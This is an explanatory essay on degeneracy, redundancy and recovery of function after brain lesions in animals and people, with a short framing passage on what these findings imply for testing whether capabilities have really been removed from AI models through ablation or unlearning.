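# Degeneracy, redundancy and recovery after brain damage, and what they imply for removing capabilities from AI models

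## What redundancy, degeneracy and recovery mean

Recovery of function is the return of an ability after damage to the part of the brain that seemed to support it. Some people speak again after a stroke in the left hemisphere, which handles language in most adults. Monkeys regain much of the use of a hand after an experimenter destroys the area of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that controls it. Something similar happens in artificial neural networks. A trained model can perform almost as well as before after researchers delete one of its components, and a model trained to stop answering questions on some subject can answer them again after a little more training.

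When researchers remove part of a brain or an AI model and an ability seems to disappear, they have shown only that performance on a particular test, at a particular time after the removal, depended on that part. Researchers in both fields often infer that the ability is gone, but it may still exist in a form the test does not detect, or other parts may be able to rebuild it quickly. This matters for AI safety because developers may want to remove a capability completely, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, and a model that fails a test may still have that capability.

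A lesion is lasting damage to part of a brain, whether caused by disease, injury or an experimenter. Ablation means switching off or deleting a chosen component of a trained artificial network to see what changes. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data, facts or skills. Lesions and ablations are defined by where they occur, whereas unlearning starts with the developer specifying what the model should no longer know or do. In most unlearning methods, further training then determines which of the model's weights change. Weights are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a network's connections.

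### Copies and equivalents

The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally drew the distinction on which much later work rests in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001). Redundancy means several copies of the same structure doing the same job, like a second identical pump in a power station. Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can perform the same function or produce the same output. (Mathematicians who study how networks learn also speak of degeneracy, for directions in which the weights can move without changing the error. That is a separate idea.)

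The genetic code is the textbook example of degeneracy. A cell reads its genes in three-letter "words", and several words can specify the same amino acid, so some spelling changes leave the protein unchanged. In the immune system, antibodies with different structures can bind the same foreign molecule. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, adds the breakdown of glucose, which can follow either of two chemical pathways, glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway. Each can replace the other if necessary, although their overall effects on the cell differ.

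That last qualification is typical of degenerate parts, which do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others, whereas exact copies succeed and fail together. Whitacre, following Edelman and Gally, links this difference to whether a system was planned. Engineers usually give each component a single function and then add spares, because overlapping functions make cause and effect hard to trace. Evolved systems don't follow this rule. A trained neural network resembles an evolved system in this respect, since nobody assigns functions to its individual units.

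One well-studied case of degeneracy is a small circuit in crustaceans that produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles of the stomach. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023) shows two simulated versions of this circuit that fire in the same pattern, although their ion channels and synapses have quite different properties. Recordings from real animals also show the same rhythm in circuits that vary. The simulations come from a 2004 search by Prinz and colleagues, who screened twenty million versions of the circuit and found the same rhythm in circuits whose synaptic strengths differed by up to two orders of magnitude (Paclet and Duprat, 2026, *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*).

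Counting solutions does not show whether they are equivalent. Paclet and Duprat argue that nobody can tell redundancy from degeneracy without observing a system under different conditions. They cite a 2021 experiment by Powell and colleagues on another stomach circuit, the crab's gastric mill. Two circuits produced the same behaviour at baseline and under one disturbance, but different behaviour under another. Testing only the first disturbance would not have revealed that the circuits differed.

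The definition also leaves open how finely to describe a structure. Paclet and Duprat discuss an illustration from a 2024 review by Albantakis and colleagues, in which four neurons send input to a fifth. If each input is strong enough on its own to make the fifth neuron fire, the reviewers call the inputs redundant. If the inputs are weak and unequal, so that only certain combinations suffice, the reviewers call those combinations degenerate. Only the synaptic strengths differ between the two cases, so the distinction depends on counting those strengths as part of the structure. This choice comes up constantly in artificial networks, whose units usually share one design and differ only in their weights. Anyone who disregarded the weights would have to call almost everything in such a network redundant.

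In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, removed pieces of cortex of various sizes from various places, and tested the rats again. Their errors depended far more on how much cortex he had removed than on where he had removed it. Lashley concluded that within large regions any part of the cortex can do the work of any other, which he called equipotentiality. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett favours degeneracy as the explanation in the notes to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, under the heading *Degeneracy and natural selection*. On this reading, the regions do different things, but many combinations of them can get a rat through a maze, since it can use sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own turns. A small lesion leaves some workable combination wherever it falls, and a large one destroys more of them, so errors grow with the size of the lesion.

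The two explanations predict different results when the test changes. If cortex is interchangeable, lesions of equal size should impair rats equally in any maze. If it is degenerate, turning off the lights should impair a rat without its touch cortex more than a rat without its visual cortex.

### Putting numbers on the distinction

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman gave both terms a mathematical form in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). Their measures rest on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit of information settles one even yes-or-no question. Call the elements of a system X, their number n, and the output O, and write I(X; O) for the information that all the elements together carry about the output. Redundancy is the information that the elements carry singly, added up, minus what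 they carry as a whole:

R = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; O) − I(X; O)

If each element contributes something of its own, the sum equals the whole and R is zero. If the elements repeat one another, the sum counts the same information several times and R is positive. Degeneracy takes in groups of every size k, from single elements up to the full system:

D = Σₖ [ average I(Xᵏ; O) − (k/n) · I(X; O) ]

The average is over all groups of size k. The term (k/n) · I(X; O) is the information a group would carry if information rose in proportion to size, with half the elements carrying half the information. D is the sum, across all sizes, of the amount by which the average exceeds this term.

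Suppose the output is a single bit and each of two elements matches it exactly. Each element alone carries 1 bit about the output, and so does the pair, so R = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. A single element's proportional share of the pair's information is 0.5 bit, so it carries 0.5 bit more than its share. The pair's share is the full 1 bit, so its excess is 0. D is the sum of these excesses, 0.5 bit.

The formula gives two exact copies a positive degeneracy score, although Tononi, Sporns and Edelman describe degeneracy as low in redundant systems, and Paclet and Duprat write that a fully redundant system is not degenerate at all. With only two elements, D is always exactly half of R, whatever the elements do, so the measure cannot separate the two properties. Three elements are enough to show a difference. For example, if the output consists of two independent bits, one element can carry the first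 bit, another the second, and the third can indicate whether the two bits agree. Any two of these elements then determine the whole output, although no two are alike.

| System | One element carries | The whole carries | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three elements, each with its own bit of a three-bit output | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies of one bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three copies of one bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |
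| Three unlike elements, any two of which fix a two-bit output | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |

The unlike elements have the same degeneracy as the three copies but half the redundancy. They also respond differently to damage. The system loses no information when any one element is removed, but loses half when a second is removed. So a value of D is not very informative without R.

These sums use plain mutual information, which is the same whether the elements drive the output or the output drives them. To isolate the elements' effect on the output, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman inject random noise into one group of elements at a time and measure how much of it reaches the output. Paclet and Duprat point out that R falls when elements jointly carry information that none carries alone, so R may be zero even when the elements' information overlaps.

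The measures are hard to compute for large networks. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, calculate that a network of 100 elements can be split in two in more than 10³⁰ ways, all of which enter the exact calculation. The measures can also give misleading results for small networks. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, cut connections in simulated networks of ten on-off units and at first found that damage raised the degeneracy score. They suspected this was because units that had lost their connections were stuck in one state. When they let every unit flip at random occasionally, the score fell as they cut more connections, as expected. Nobody can carry out the exact calculation for a whole brain or a large language model, so in practice claims that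 either is degenerate rest on what happens when someone damages it.

*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two words for different quantities. It works within a theory that treats perception and action as updating beliefs about what causes one's sensations. Degeneracy is the entropy, or spread, of those beliefs after seeing the evidence, and redundancy is the "complexity cost", or how far the beliefs had to move from where they started. The paper's example is lifting a cup, which either hand can do. Someone who knows only that the cup went up should consider left and right equally likely, which gives an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two options. Redundancy depends on what the person expected beforehand. Someone who expected to use the nearer hand, and did, has barely changed their beliefs, so redundancy is low. It is higher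 for someone who thought either hand equally likely and then used the right.

The cup example fits the older meaning of degeneracy well enough, since someone who injures one hand can still lift the cup with the other. The meaning of redundancy has changed more. Edelman and Gally used the word for a reserve of spare copies. In this scheme it means using more than a task needs, such as both hands for a cup that needs one, and according to the theory the brain keeps it low. Results in both schemes are expressed in bits, but they are not comparable.

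### What a single lesion can miss

Degeneracy can mislead investigators who use the oldest method in neuropsychology, which is to find what a patient can no longer do and attribute that ability to the damaged area. If either of two brain systems is enough for reading a word aloud, patients with damage to only one of them will read normally. An investigator who studies patients with damage to one system or the other will wrongly conclude that neither is involved in reading, because only patients with damage to both will fail. Price and Friston (2002) make this argument in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*. They add that brain scans of healthy people do not solve the problem, because if both systems are active during reading, a scan cannot show that either would be enough alone.

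Price and Friston propose alternating between the two methods. Researchers can scan a patient who still reads despite damage to a known reading area, see which regions are active, and then look for patients with damage to both that area and the active regions. Animal experimenters can use a more direct method, the double lesion, in which they damage or silence a second area after recovery to find out what the recovered function depends on. Several groups have done this in monkeys. Sajid and colleagues call the effect of two lesions superadditive when the combined loss exceeds the sum of the losses from each alone, as in the reading example, where neither lesion alone impairs reading but the two together abolish it.

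Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, distinguish several ways degenerate systems can be arranged within one brain or across people. Two systems in one brain may both be active during a task, or one may stay latent until the other fails. Alternatively, each person may have only one system for the task, with different people having different systems. A lesion to a given area then abolishes the ability in some patients and spares it in others, so the group average does not describe any individual patient. The systems may also use similar mechanisms or different mental strategies to reach the same answer.

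Geneticists face the same difficulty when they delete a gene from an animal and see little change. The review *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* (2019) warns against misreading such "knockout" experiments, because the animal's biology continually compensates for the missing gene. Ablation experiments on language models can be misread in the same way, especially because later components sometimes compensate for an ablated one within the same computation, which researchers call self-repair.

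If damaging a part causes no deficit, that is weak evidence that the part plays no role. A deficit is better evidence that the part mattered, but it does not show that the part was the only one able to do the job, or that the loss will last.

### How performance comes back

Performance can return after a lesion for quite different reasons, and a test score alone seldom distinguishes them.

Sometimes an ability returns without relearning because the injury never destroyed it. Diaschisis is a temporary loss of function in an intact brain area caused by damage to a connected area. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term early in the twentieth century. The intact area stops working properly because it has lost some of its usual input, and the function returns as the area's activity settles. Testing in the first days after the injury therefore overestimates what the lesion destroyed.

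Unmasking occurs when an existing but weak or unused route becomes effective after the main one is lost. Noppeney and colleagues' latent systems may be unmasked in this way. The lesion has destroyed the normal means of doing the task, so the recovered ability depends on a different structure, which may do the task less well. A double lesion is the natural test, because silencing the other route should remove the recovered ability.

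Relearning requires practice. Training changes connections until the person or animal can do the task again. These changes often occur in the spared tissue of the damaged system, in many cases right beside the lesion, though other structures may also take part. Relearning is hard to distinguish from unmasking because practice may be what strengthens a weak route. Patients are also usually recovering from diaschisis during the same weeks of rehabilitation, which makes relearning harder to identify.

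Compensation means reaching the same goal by a different behaviour. For example, a man whose right hand is weak after a stroke might lift a cup with his left. He would pass a test of whether he can lift the cup, even though his right hand has not recovered. Whether he counts as recovered therefore depends on which ability is being tested. He may care only about lifting the cup, but a scientist who wants to know whether the old circuit works again has to examine how he uses his right hand. Researchers look for compensation by recording how a subject performs a movement, or by setting a task that rules out the substitute behaviour.

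Relearning can also be measured by savings, and this measurement applies directly to artificial networks. Savings means relearning something faster than it was first learned, which is a sign that traces of it remain. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the method in 1885, using himself as the subject. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and counted how much work it took to learn them again. If a list needs 20 repetitions at first and 12 later, the saving is 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent, so someone who can't recite any of a list may still have retained a good deal of it.

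Faster learning can also come from general skill rather than a trace of the old material. Someone who has memorised many lists, for example, will memorise a new one more quickly. Experimenters should therefore compare against a learner who has the same general skills but has never met the material. They can only approximate such a learner with people and animals, but with AI models they can build one. This never-trained control is a model trained from scratch without the material that the other model was made to unlearn. If the control needs 1,000 steps of training to reach a given score on that material and the unlearned model needs only 100, the unlearned model has kept most of what the skill requires, even if it failed every question before the training began. If both need about 1,000 steps, that test has found no sign of the old learning.

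## Rats and zebra finches: skills lost when an area is silenced, kept when it is destroyed

People recovering from a stroke practise walking, reaching and talking all day, so it is hard to tell whether they improve by relearning or because diaschisis fades. Separating the two requires a skill that the subject cannot practise during recovery. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on two such skills, a timed lever press in rats and courtship song in zebra finches. The researchers disabled one brain area in each species, either temporarily with a drug or permanently with a lesion. The drug ruined both skills, but animals with lesions performed them almost normally when tested days later.

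### Two lever presses, 700 milliseconds apart

The rats earned a drop of water by pressing a lever, waiting 700 milliseconds and pressing it again. At first a wide range of intervals earned the reward, but the range narrowed as the rats improved. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), learning took 10,000 to 15,000 trials, and each rat filled the gap between presses with its own routine, such as scratching the wall. These routines hardly varied from trial to trial, so a new routine after a lesion would show that the rat was compensating for the damage.

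Kawai, Markman and colleagues had already destroyed the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, in rats trained on this task (*Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, 2015). The rats performed the task with their old routines on their first day back, although most neuroscientists would have expected the skill to disappear. Only 1 of 11 rats showed a significant effect of the lesions, according to *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* (2015), lecture slides by Bence Ölveczky, whose Harvard laboratory ran both studies.

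Otchy and colleagues then silenced motor cortex in five trained rats by injecting muscimol, a drug that stops neurons firing for some hours, into the area controlling the paw each rat mainly used. Testing began an hour and a half later and lasted only ten minutes, so the rats had little chance to work around the problem. A trial counted as a success if the interval fell within 20 per cent of the target, or between 560 and 840 milliseconds for most of the rats. The success rate dropped sharply and the paw movements lost their usual form. Injections of salt solution had no effect. Two rats that later received larger doses pressed the lever only a few times and earned no rewards.

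The drug did more harm than the lesions even though it reached less of the cortex. The lesions covered more than 23 cubic millimetres across both hemispheres. The drug went into only one hemisphere, and earlier studies that injected ten times the volume found effects over only 4 to 14 cubic millimetres.

Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes one rat that went through both procedures. Ölveczky accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex while injecting muscimol, then decided to destroy the area with a toxin to see what would happen. The drug had disrupted the skill, but ten days after the lesion, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly. One animal is limited evidence, but comparing it with itself avoids a problem in the group comparison, where the scores for lesioned rats come from the earlier experiment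 and from the second week of retraining, after those rats had practised again. The first-day results of Kawai and colleagues largely resolve that concern.

Briefly stimulating the motor cortex also disrupted the skill, even though rats could perform the skill without this piece of cortex. In five more rats, Otchy and colleagues made motor cortex neurons sensitive to light and switched on a light at the first lever press. One second of light lowered the success rate. A 50-millisecond flash, tested in three rats, also lowered it, but by less. Neither caused any visible movement in a resting rat.

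### What happens in the next area along

The likely explanation is that circuits deeper in the brain perform the routine but falter when their input from the motor cortex suddenly changes. But researchers had not mapped the circuits for the lever task, so Otchy and colleagues tested the idea in zebra finches, whose song circuit is much better known. A male finch learns one song when young and repeats it with very little variation. An area called HVC (the letters are its full name) controls the song's timing. Another area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory signals, which make HVC's neurons more likely to fire.

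The researchers completely destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds stayed silent until the second day after surgery, then sang syllables that matched their old ones. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif. They usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their structure and resembled a young bird's babbling. In one bird, the breakdown was already clear three minutes after an injection. The syllable lengths in these degraded songs were statistically indistinguishable from those of birds that had lost HVC itself.

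This could have happened because the drug leaked into HVC. To check, Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, and the songs stayed normal. An earlier study had found no obvious effect on song from inactivating Nif in adult birds. Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative, partly because it is unclear how much drug those birds received.

The crucial changes after a lesion probably happen while the birds are still silent from surgery. Otchy and colleagues therefore implanted electrodes in 11 birds, let them recover, and then destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while the birds were awake and singing. They recorded from HVC on the same side. The main results come from the only four birds in which the current destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif.

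HVC's background activity collapsed as soon as it lost the input from Nif. It then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours, so roughly 63 per cent of the lost activity returned in that time and 86 per cent within seven hours. The birds began singing again after 1.3 hours on average, before HVC had recovered. Some of these early songs were unrecognisable. Others contained the right syllables, but the HVC activity accompanying them was quite different from before.

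The songs returned to their old form by the second day. The pattern of HVC activity during singing did not recover until the third day, when it differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in such recordings. Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current had destroyed, the less HVC's activity resembled its old pattern immediately afterwards (a correlation of −0.91). That makes it unlikely that the current itself caused the disturbance.

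This is a direct observation of diaschisis. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC recovered through homeostatic regulation, in which neurons keep their activity near its usual level by becoming easier to excite when they fire too little and harder to excite when they fire too much. Researchers had already described a similar recovery in the crustacean pyloric circuit after it lost outside input.

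### A chain of neurons that repairs its own timing

Otchy and colleagues tested whether such adjustments could be enough by simulating HVC as a chain of 1,200 neurons in 80 groups of 15. Every neuron in a group sends signals to every neuron in the next group. A "song" starts when the first group fires, and the activity passes down the chain. Each neuron also receives input from Nif, which brings it closer to the voltage at which it fires.

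Without Nif, the signals from the previous group often fail to bring a neuron to that voltage. Fewer neurons fire in each group, so the next group gets weaker input. The activity travels more slowly and often dies out before the end of the chain. After every run, the model lowers a neuron's firing threshold by a thousandth of a millivolt if it did not fire at all, and raises it by the same amount if it fired too much. Over several thousand runs, the neurons become excitable enough for the activity to reach the end of the chain again without Nif.

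The model predicts that birds will temporarily cut their songs short and sing more slowly, and the birds with lesions on one side did both. Only tempo failed to recover fully. After a week, birds that had lost Nif on both sides produced normal syllables but still sang more slowly than before.

The model is weaker evidence than the recordings. Otchy and colleagues chose its settings to approximate their experimental results, and they did not measure the excitability of individual HVC neurons. They also tried adjusting how easily current leaks out of a neuron, or the strength of its connections, and both rules worked about as well as changing the threshold. So homeostatic adjustment could explain the recovery, but the model doesn't show which adjustment the birds' neurons make.

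More recent work supports the idea of a self-sustaining chain. UT Southwestern's *Birds' songs may help unlock brain patterns behind speech* (2026) describes experiments in which Massimo Trusel, Todd Roberts and colleagues controlled the activity of the areas that send input to HVC. Once a song had begun, HVC could complete it without any of them. When they excited HVC itself with a flash of light lasting milliseconds, the birds stopped and restarted the song from the beginning, as expected if the flash had restarted the chain. These results fit the normal songs of birds without Nif, but they make the severe effect of muscimol somewhat harder to explain.

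The same experiments indicated that HVC does need input from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to start a song. Danish, Aronov and Fee (2017), in *Rhythmic syllable-related activity in a songbird motor thalamic nucleus*, found that after complete lesions of the thalamic area Uva, birds stopped singing to females and produced only something like babbling when alone, and homeostasis did not restore their song.

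### Why this was not relearning

A rat without access to the lever cannot learn by trial and error which movements earn water, and a bird that is not singing cannot hear its mistakes. So if the skill has returned by the animal's first opportunity to use it, the animal has not relearned it. The details of the rats' behaviour also suggest that they did not relearn the task, because a rat that had would probably have settled on a different routine.

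This argument applies to the rats and to the birds with lesions on both sides, but not to the four birds whose HVC activity was recorded, because they were singing again within hours. Practice seems an incomplete explanation even in those four, since the pattern of activity in HVC recovered mainly overnight, when they were not singing.

Even without practice, the damage could have unmasked a backup circuit in the rat's brain. Scientific American argues that the rats recovered because the damaged circuit was never involved, as a brain cannot switch circuits without practice, but testing that assumption would take a double lesion. The finches provide better evidence on this point. HVC is essential to normal song, and its own earlier pattern of activity returned, so there is no need to suppose that another area replaced Nif.

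### Needed for learning, not for performing

Kawai and colleagues also destroyed motor cortex in rats that had never seen the lever. These rats pressed it much as other beginners did, but never developed a consistent routine. Ölveczky compares 11 such rats with 15 intact ones over as many as 40,000 trials, and the lesioned rats' timing stayed far more variable. This makes it even less plausible that the trained rats succeeded by relearning, since they would have had to relearn without the area that beginners need.

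Ölveczky thinks motor cortex helps circuits below the cortex learn a routine and is no longer needed once they can produce it reliably. Later work from his laboratory found that motor cortex does this partly through the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, rats with damage to the outer part of the striatum failed to master the task even after 30,000 trials. Learning also required the motor cortex neurons that connect to that part.

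The finding does not extend to every skill. Kawai (2014), *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that rats trained to make precise movements with a joystick got worse after motor cortex lesions. People also need motor cortex for fine control of the fingers. The lever task was designed not to require such dexterity, and the rats had practiced it for thousands of trials. A half-learned routine might well have suffered more. Zebra finch song is equally well practiced, so these results don't show what happens to abilities that are new or vary from one occasion to the next.

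### The same song from an altered circuit

After Nif lesions, both the song and the activity behind it returned to their original state. In *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, Torok and colleagues found a case in which the song recovered but the activity did not return to its original state. They used a virus to deliver part of the tetanus toxin to inhibitory neurons in HVC, which normally limit other neurons' firing. The toxin permanently stops these neurons from sending signals. The birds sang normally for a day or two, but within ten days their songs bore no resemblance to the originals. After a month the songs had not improved. The old songs began to return only after 40 to 70 days, and by about day 70 all the treated birds sang songs very close to their originals.

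Only some measures of activity in HVC returned to normal along with the song. In birds resting in the dark, HVC neurons fired more than usual three days after the injection, but less than usual at 20 days and at 70 days or more, when the song had recovered. In RA, the next area on the way to the vocal muscles, firing changed in the opposite direction and stayed higher than usual. The birds were apparently producing the same song from a different circuit state, which is the kind of degeneracy seen in the simulated stomach circuits. However, recordings from resting birds cannot show how HVC behaved during song.

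The experiment involved few birds, with four in the recordings at 70 days. Its reviewers had a more basic doubt, that Torok and colleagues had neither shown directly that the virus reached inhibitory neurons nor measured its effect on them. The paper also reported that three birds recovered without LMAN, an area that young finches need to learn their song. A reviewer objected that it gave example recordings of these birds but no measurements of the recovery.

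The birds sang badly for weeks before they sang well, so practice might have helped. In an earlier experiment, however, members of the same group silenced excitatory neurons in HVC, and the song recovered in about two weeks without practice. In Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again*, the neuroscientist Carlos Lois infers that the original song remains "stored somewhere in the brain" and guides the rewiring, though nobody knows where. By contrast, Thompson, Wu and colleagues found in *Auditory-Dependent Vocal Recovery in Adult Male Zebra Finches* that birds with small lesions of HVC regained their song in about a week, and that this recovery depended on hearing.

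### When to test

Researchers have often preferred temporary silencing to lesions because it gives the brain no time to compensate. But the results from rats and finches show that an early test can overstate what a part does, because diaschisis adds to the deficit. Waiting lets the diaschisis settle, but it also gives other circuits time to take over, so a later test can understate what the part did. The neurons silenced in Torok's birds would have seemed indispensable to song at day 10, but almost unimportant to someone who first listened at day 70.

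Otchy and colleagues borrow a distinction from genetics. A part is instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks, and permissive if the system merely needs its activity to run. Nif is permissive for adult song. Motor cortex is permissive for the practised lever routine but instructive while a rat is learning it. Tests on trained rats alone could not have revealed its role in learning. Recovery from diaschisis may similarly account for part of the early recovery of speech after a stroke. Researchers who ablate a component of a language model also remove it suddenly, but a model with fixed weights does not readjust over the following days.

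The safest course is to test at several times, withhold practice between tests, and record from the connected areas. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that suddenly inhibiting the cortex of mice trained to reach for a food pellet prevented the reach or froze it midway, and concludes that the skill requires cortical activity. This conclusion may well be right, because reaching and grasping demand dexterity, and lesions impair dexterous skills. But sudden inhibition alone could not establish it, because silencing motor cortex also stopped rats from performing a routine they could still perform after it was destroyed.

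## Hand movement after damage to the motor cortex

A rat can still perform a practised lever routine after losing its motor cortex. A monkey that loses the part of motor cortex controlling its hand can no longer pick up small pieces of food, but it regains some or all of this dexterity over the following weeks or months. Many neuroscientists have supposed that neighbouring cortex takes over the function of the dead tissue, because maps of the motor cortex change as the animals improve.

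To make such a map, an experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the cortex at many points, passes a small current at each, and notes which part of the body moves. The points where the current moves the fingers or wrist make up the hand map.

### Two recoveries with opposite maps

*Neural Substrates for the Effects of Rehabilitative Training on Motor Recovery* (Nudo and colleagues, 1996) studied squirrel monkeys that had learned to take food pellets out of small wells. According to Discover's *Exercising the Brain*, the researchers mapped the brains of 13 monkeys and made small lesions in nine of them to imitate a stroke. The lesions killed only part of the hand area.

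Some of the monkeys went back to intensive practice five days after the lesion and regained their former dexterity in three to four weeks. The researchers mapped three of them before the lesion and again after recovery. At some points where the current had moved the elbow or shoulder, it now moved the fingers or wrist. Training had kept the surviving hand area from shrinking, and in some animals the hand map had spread. Nudo and colleagues suggested that the undamaged motor cortex might play an important part in recovery. A later review, *Role of Adaptive Plasticity in Recovery of Function* (Nudo, Plautz and Frost, 2001), argues that experience after an injury may usefully reshape the remaining cortex.

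The same group had left other monkeys untrained after similar lesions. These monkeys took about two months to recover, but they became as dexterous as before. Their hand maps shrank, and elbow and shoulder points replaced many of the finger points next to the lesion. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a review by the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer, compares the two experiments. Monkeys don't seem to need a larger hand map to recover, since the untrained ones recovered with a smaller one.

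The two experiments still allow a weaker claim, that the larger map helped the trained monkeys recover sooner. A third experiment, by Barbay and colleagues in 2006, is some evidence against any close link between the map and recovery. Five monkeys that did not start training until a month after the lesion recovered about as well as those that trained early, but training no longer preserved the hand map. Makin and Krakauer also point out that when healthy animals learn a new movement, their maps expand at first and then contract while the skill remains. They conclude that a changed map is a sign that an animal has trained, and that the improvement has some other cause.

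### Silencing a second area after recovery

Maps can show that an area has changed, but testing whether the recovered hand depends on that area takes a second lesion there. Liu and Rouiller (1999), in *Mechanisms of recovery of dexterity following unilateral lesion of the sensorimotor cortex*, ran this test on two adult macaques trained to grip small objects between finger and thumb. They mapped the hand area of the motor cortex on both sides of the brain, then injected a toxin to destroy the hand area that controlled each monkey's preferred hand. The toxin also spread into much of the neighbouring area that receives touch from the hand.

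Within minutes the monkeys lost all dexterity in that hand, and none returned for one to two months. Dexterity then improved over three to four months and levelled off at about 30 per cent of the original score. Nine months after the lesion, Liu and Rouiller stimulated the motor cortex again. No point on either side of the brain produced a visible movement of the recovered hand, so this time there was no new hand map to explain the improvement.

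They then used muscimol, the drug from the rat and finch experiments, to silence the remaining candidate regions one at a time. Silencing either what was left of the damaged motor cortex or the intact motor cortex on the other side had no effect on the recovered grip. But silencing the premotor cortex on the damaged side eliminated the recovered dexterity. The premotor cortex lies just in front of the motor cortex, helps to prepare movements and has its own representation of the hand.

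The experiment is a good example of a double-lesion test because it includes areas whose silencing made no difference. Without those results, a sceptic could say that any injection into a recovering brain would disrupt a delicate grip. The result is also a case of degeneracy, though the premotor cortex performed much less well than the original area.

The experiment also has weaknesses. It used only two monkeys, and they regained less than a third of their dexterity, which Makin and Krakauer's description of "significant recovery" makes easy to miss. They also write that lesions of the premotor cortex brought the deficit back, but the experiment used muscimol, a drug with reversible effects. As in the finches, muscimol may also have exaggerated how much the behaviour depended on the silenced area. It is harder to explain away the finding that silencing the motor cortex had no effect.

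The answer may also depend on the species and the size of the lesion. In rats with large strokes, Biernaskie and colleagues (2005) abolished the recovery by inactivating the motor cortex on the undamaged side. The same inactivation had made no difference in Liu and Rouiller's monkeys.

### Neurons that respond more reliably to the same whisker

Electrical maps and drug injections both involve thousands of neurons at once. If spared cortex takes over a lost function, individual neurons should start doing something new. Zeiger, Marosi and colleagues (2021), in *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits*, looked for such neurons in mice. They studied touch rather than movement because each of a mouse's large whiskers has its own small patch of cortex, called a barrel, and an experimenter can destroy one barrel and leave most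 of its neighbours intact.

The researchers destroyed the barrel of one whisker, C1, with a stroke and watched neurons in a nearby barrel, D3, through a window in the skull. Before the stroke, about 33 per cent of the neurons in the D3 barrel responded to the D3 whisker and 14 per cent to C1. The share responding to C1 fell below 2 per cent five days after the stroke and was still below its old level a month later. It would have risen if the cortex was replacing what it had lost. The researchers also used a second method, which permanently labels neurons active during a few hours of exploration, and found no extra neurons responding to C1 two months after the stroke.

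Perhaps the mice did not need to improve because they could use their other whiskers. Zeiger and colleagues therefore spent a month plucking every whisker on that side of the face except C1. In healthy mice, this makes neurons shift their responses towards the remaining whisker. After the stroke, the share of neurons responding to C1 in both plucked and unplucked mice returned to its old level within one to two months, but rose no higher. Those neurons did become more reliable in the plucked mice. Before the stroke they responded to about 23 per cent of touches, and 13 days after it to about 31 per cent, while in unplucked mice the figure dropped.

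So forced use strengthened an existing minority of neurons without adding to their number. However, the mice were under light anaesthesia during the recordings, and the experiment did not measure whether they could feel any better with the whisker. A count of neurons also cannot show whether some started responding to the C1 whisker while others stopped. Zeiger and colleagues accept that other parts of the cortex may behave differently. In 2008 Winship and Murphy found a small population of limb neurons with broader responses after a stroke, though they compared different mice before and after.

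### Unmasking or reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer use these experiments, and others on blindness, deafness and amputation, to argue that the adult brain does not reorganise after injury, and they extend the argument to early development. They accept that people recover and that connections change in strength, but reject the idea that an area of cortex can take on a new kind of work. On their account, recovery comes from unmasking capacity that existed before the injury.

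They set three conditions for calling a change reorganisation. The area must receive a new input or, in motor cortex, produce a new output. It must perform a computation that it does not perform in a typical brain. The rest of the brain must also use both, so that they affect behaviour. A stronger response to an input that was always there meets none of these conditions. Examples are the C1 neurons in the D3 barrel and a premotor area that already had a hand representation.

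Some apparent takeovers may come from the way researchers draw their maps. In one experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe, researchers scanned people's brains and assigned each spot in the hand area to the finger that excited it most. They then numbed the index finger and drew the map again with the other four fingers. The neighbouring fingers seemed to have taken over the index finger's territory. But the researchers found the same apparent takeover when they redrew the map from the first scan, taken before the numbing, without the index finger. Those spots had already responded to the neighbouring fingers, but the original map showed only the finger that excited each spot most.

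Amputation is a more famous case. In monkeys that had lost all feeling from an arm, neurons in the hand area began to respond to touches on the face. Inactivating the part of the brainstem that relays touch from the hand abolished these responses, but inactivating the face area of the cortex did not. So the face signals were entering the hand's pathway well below the cortex, and the hand area was still receiving input from its usual source. *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys* likewise traces the enlarged face map of adult monkeys to the brainstem, although it calls the change there reorganisation.

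Makin and Krakauer think the hand most likely recovers because surviving pathways from the cortex to the brainstem and spinal cord get stronger. These pathways may be too sparse or weak to matter much in a healthy animal. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence against the enlarged map as an explanation.

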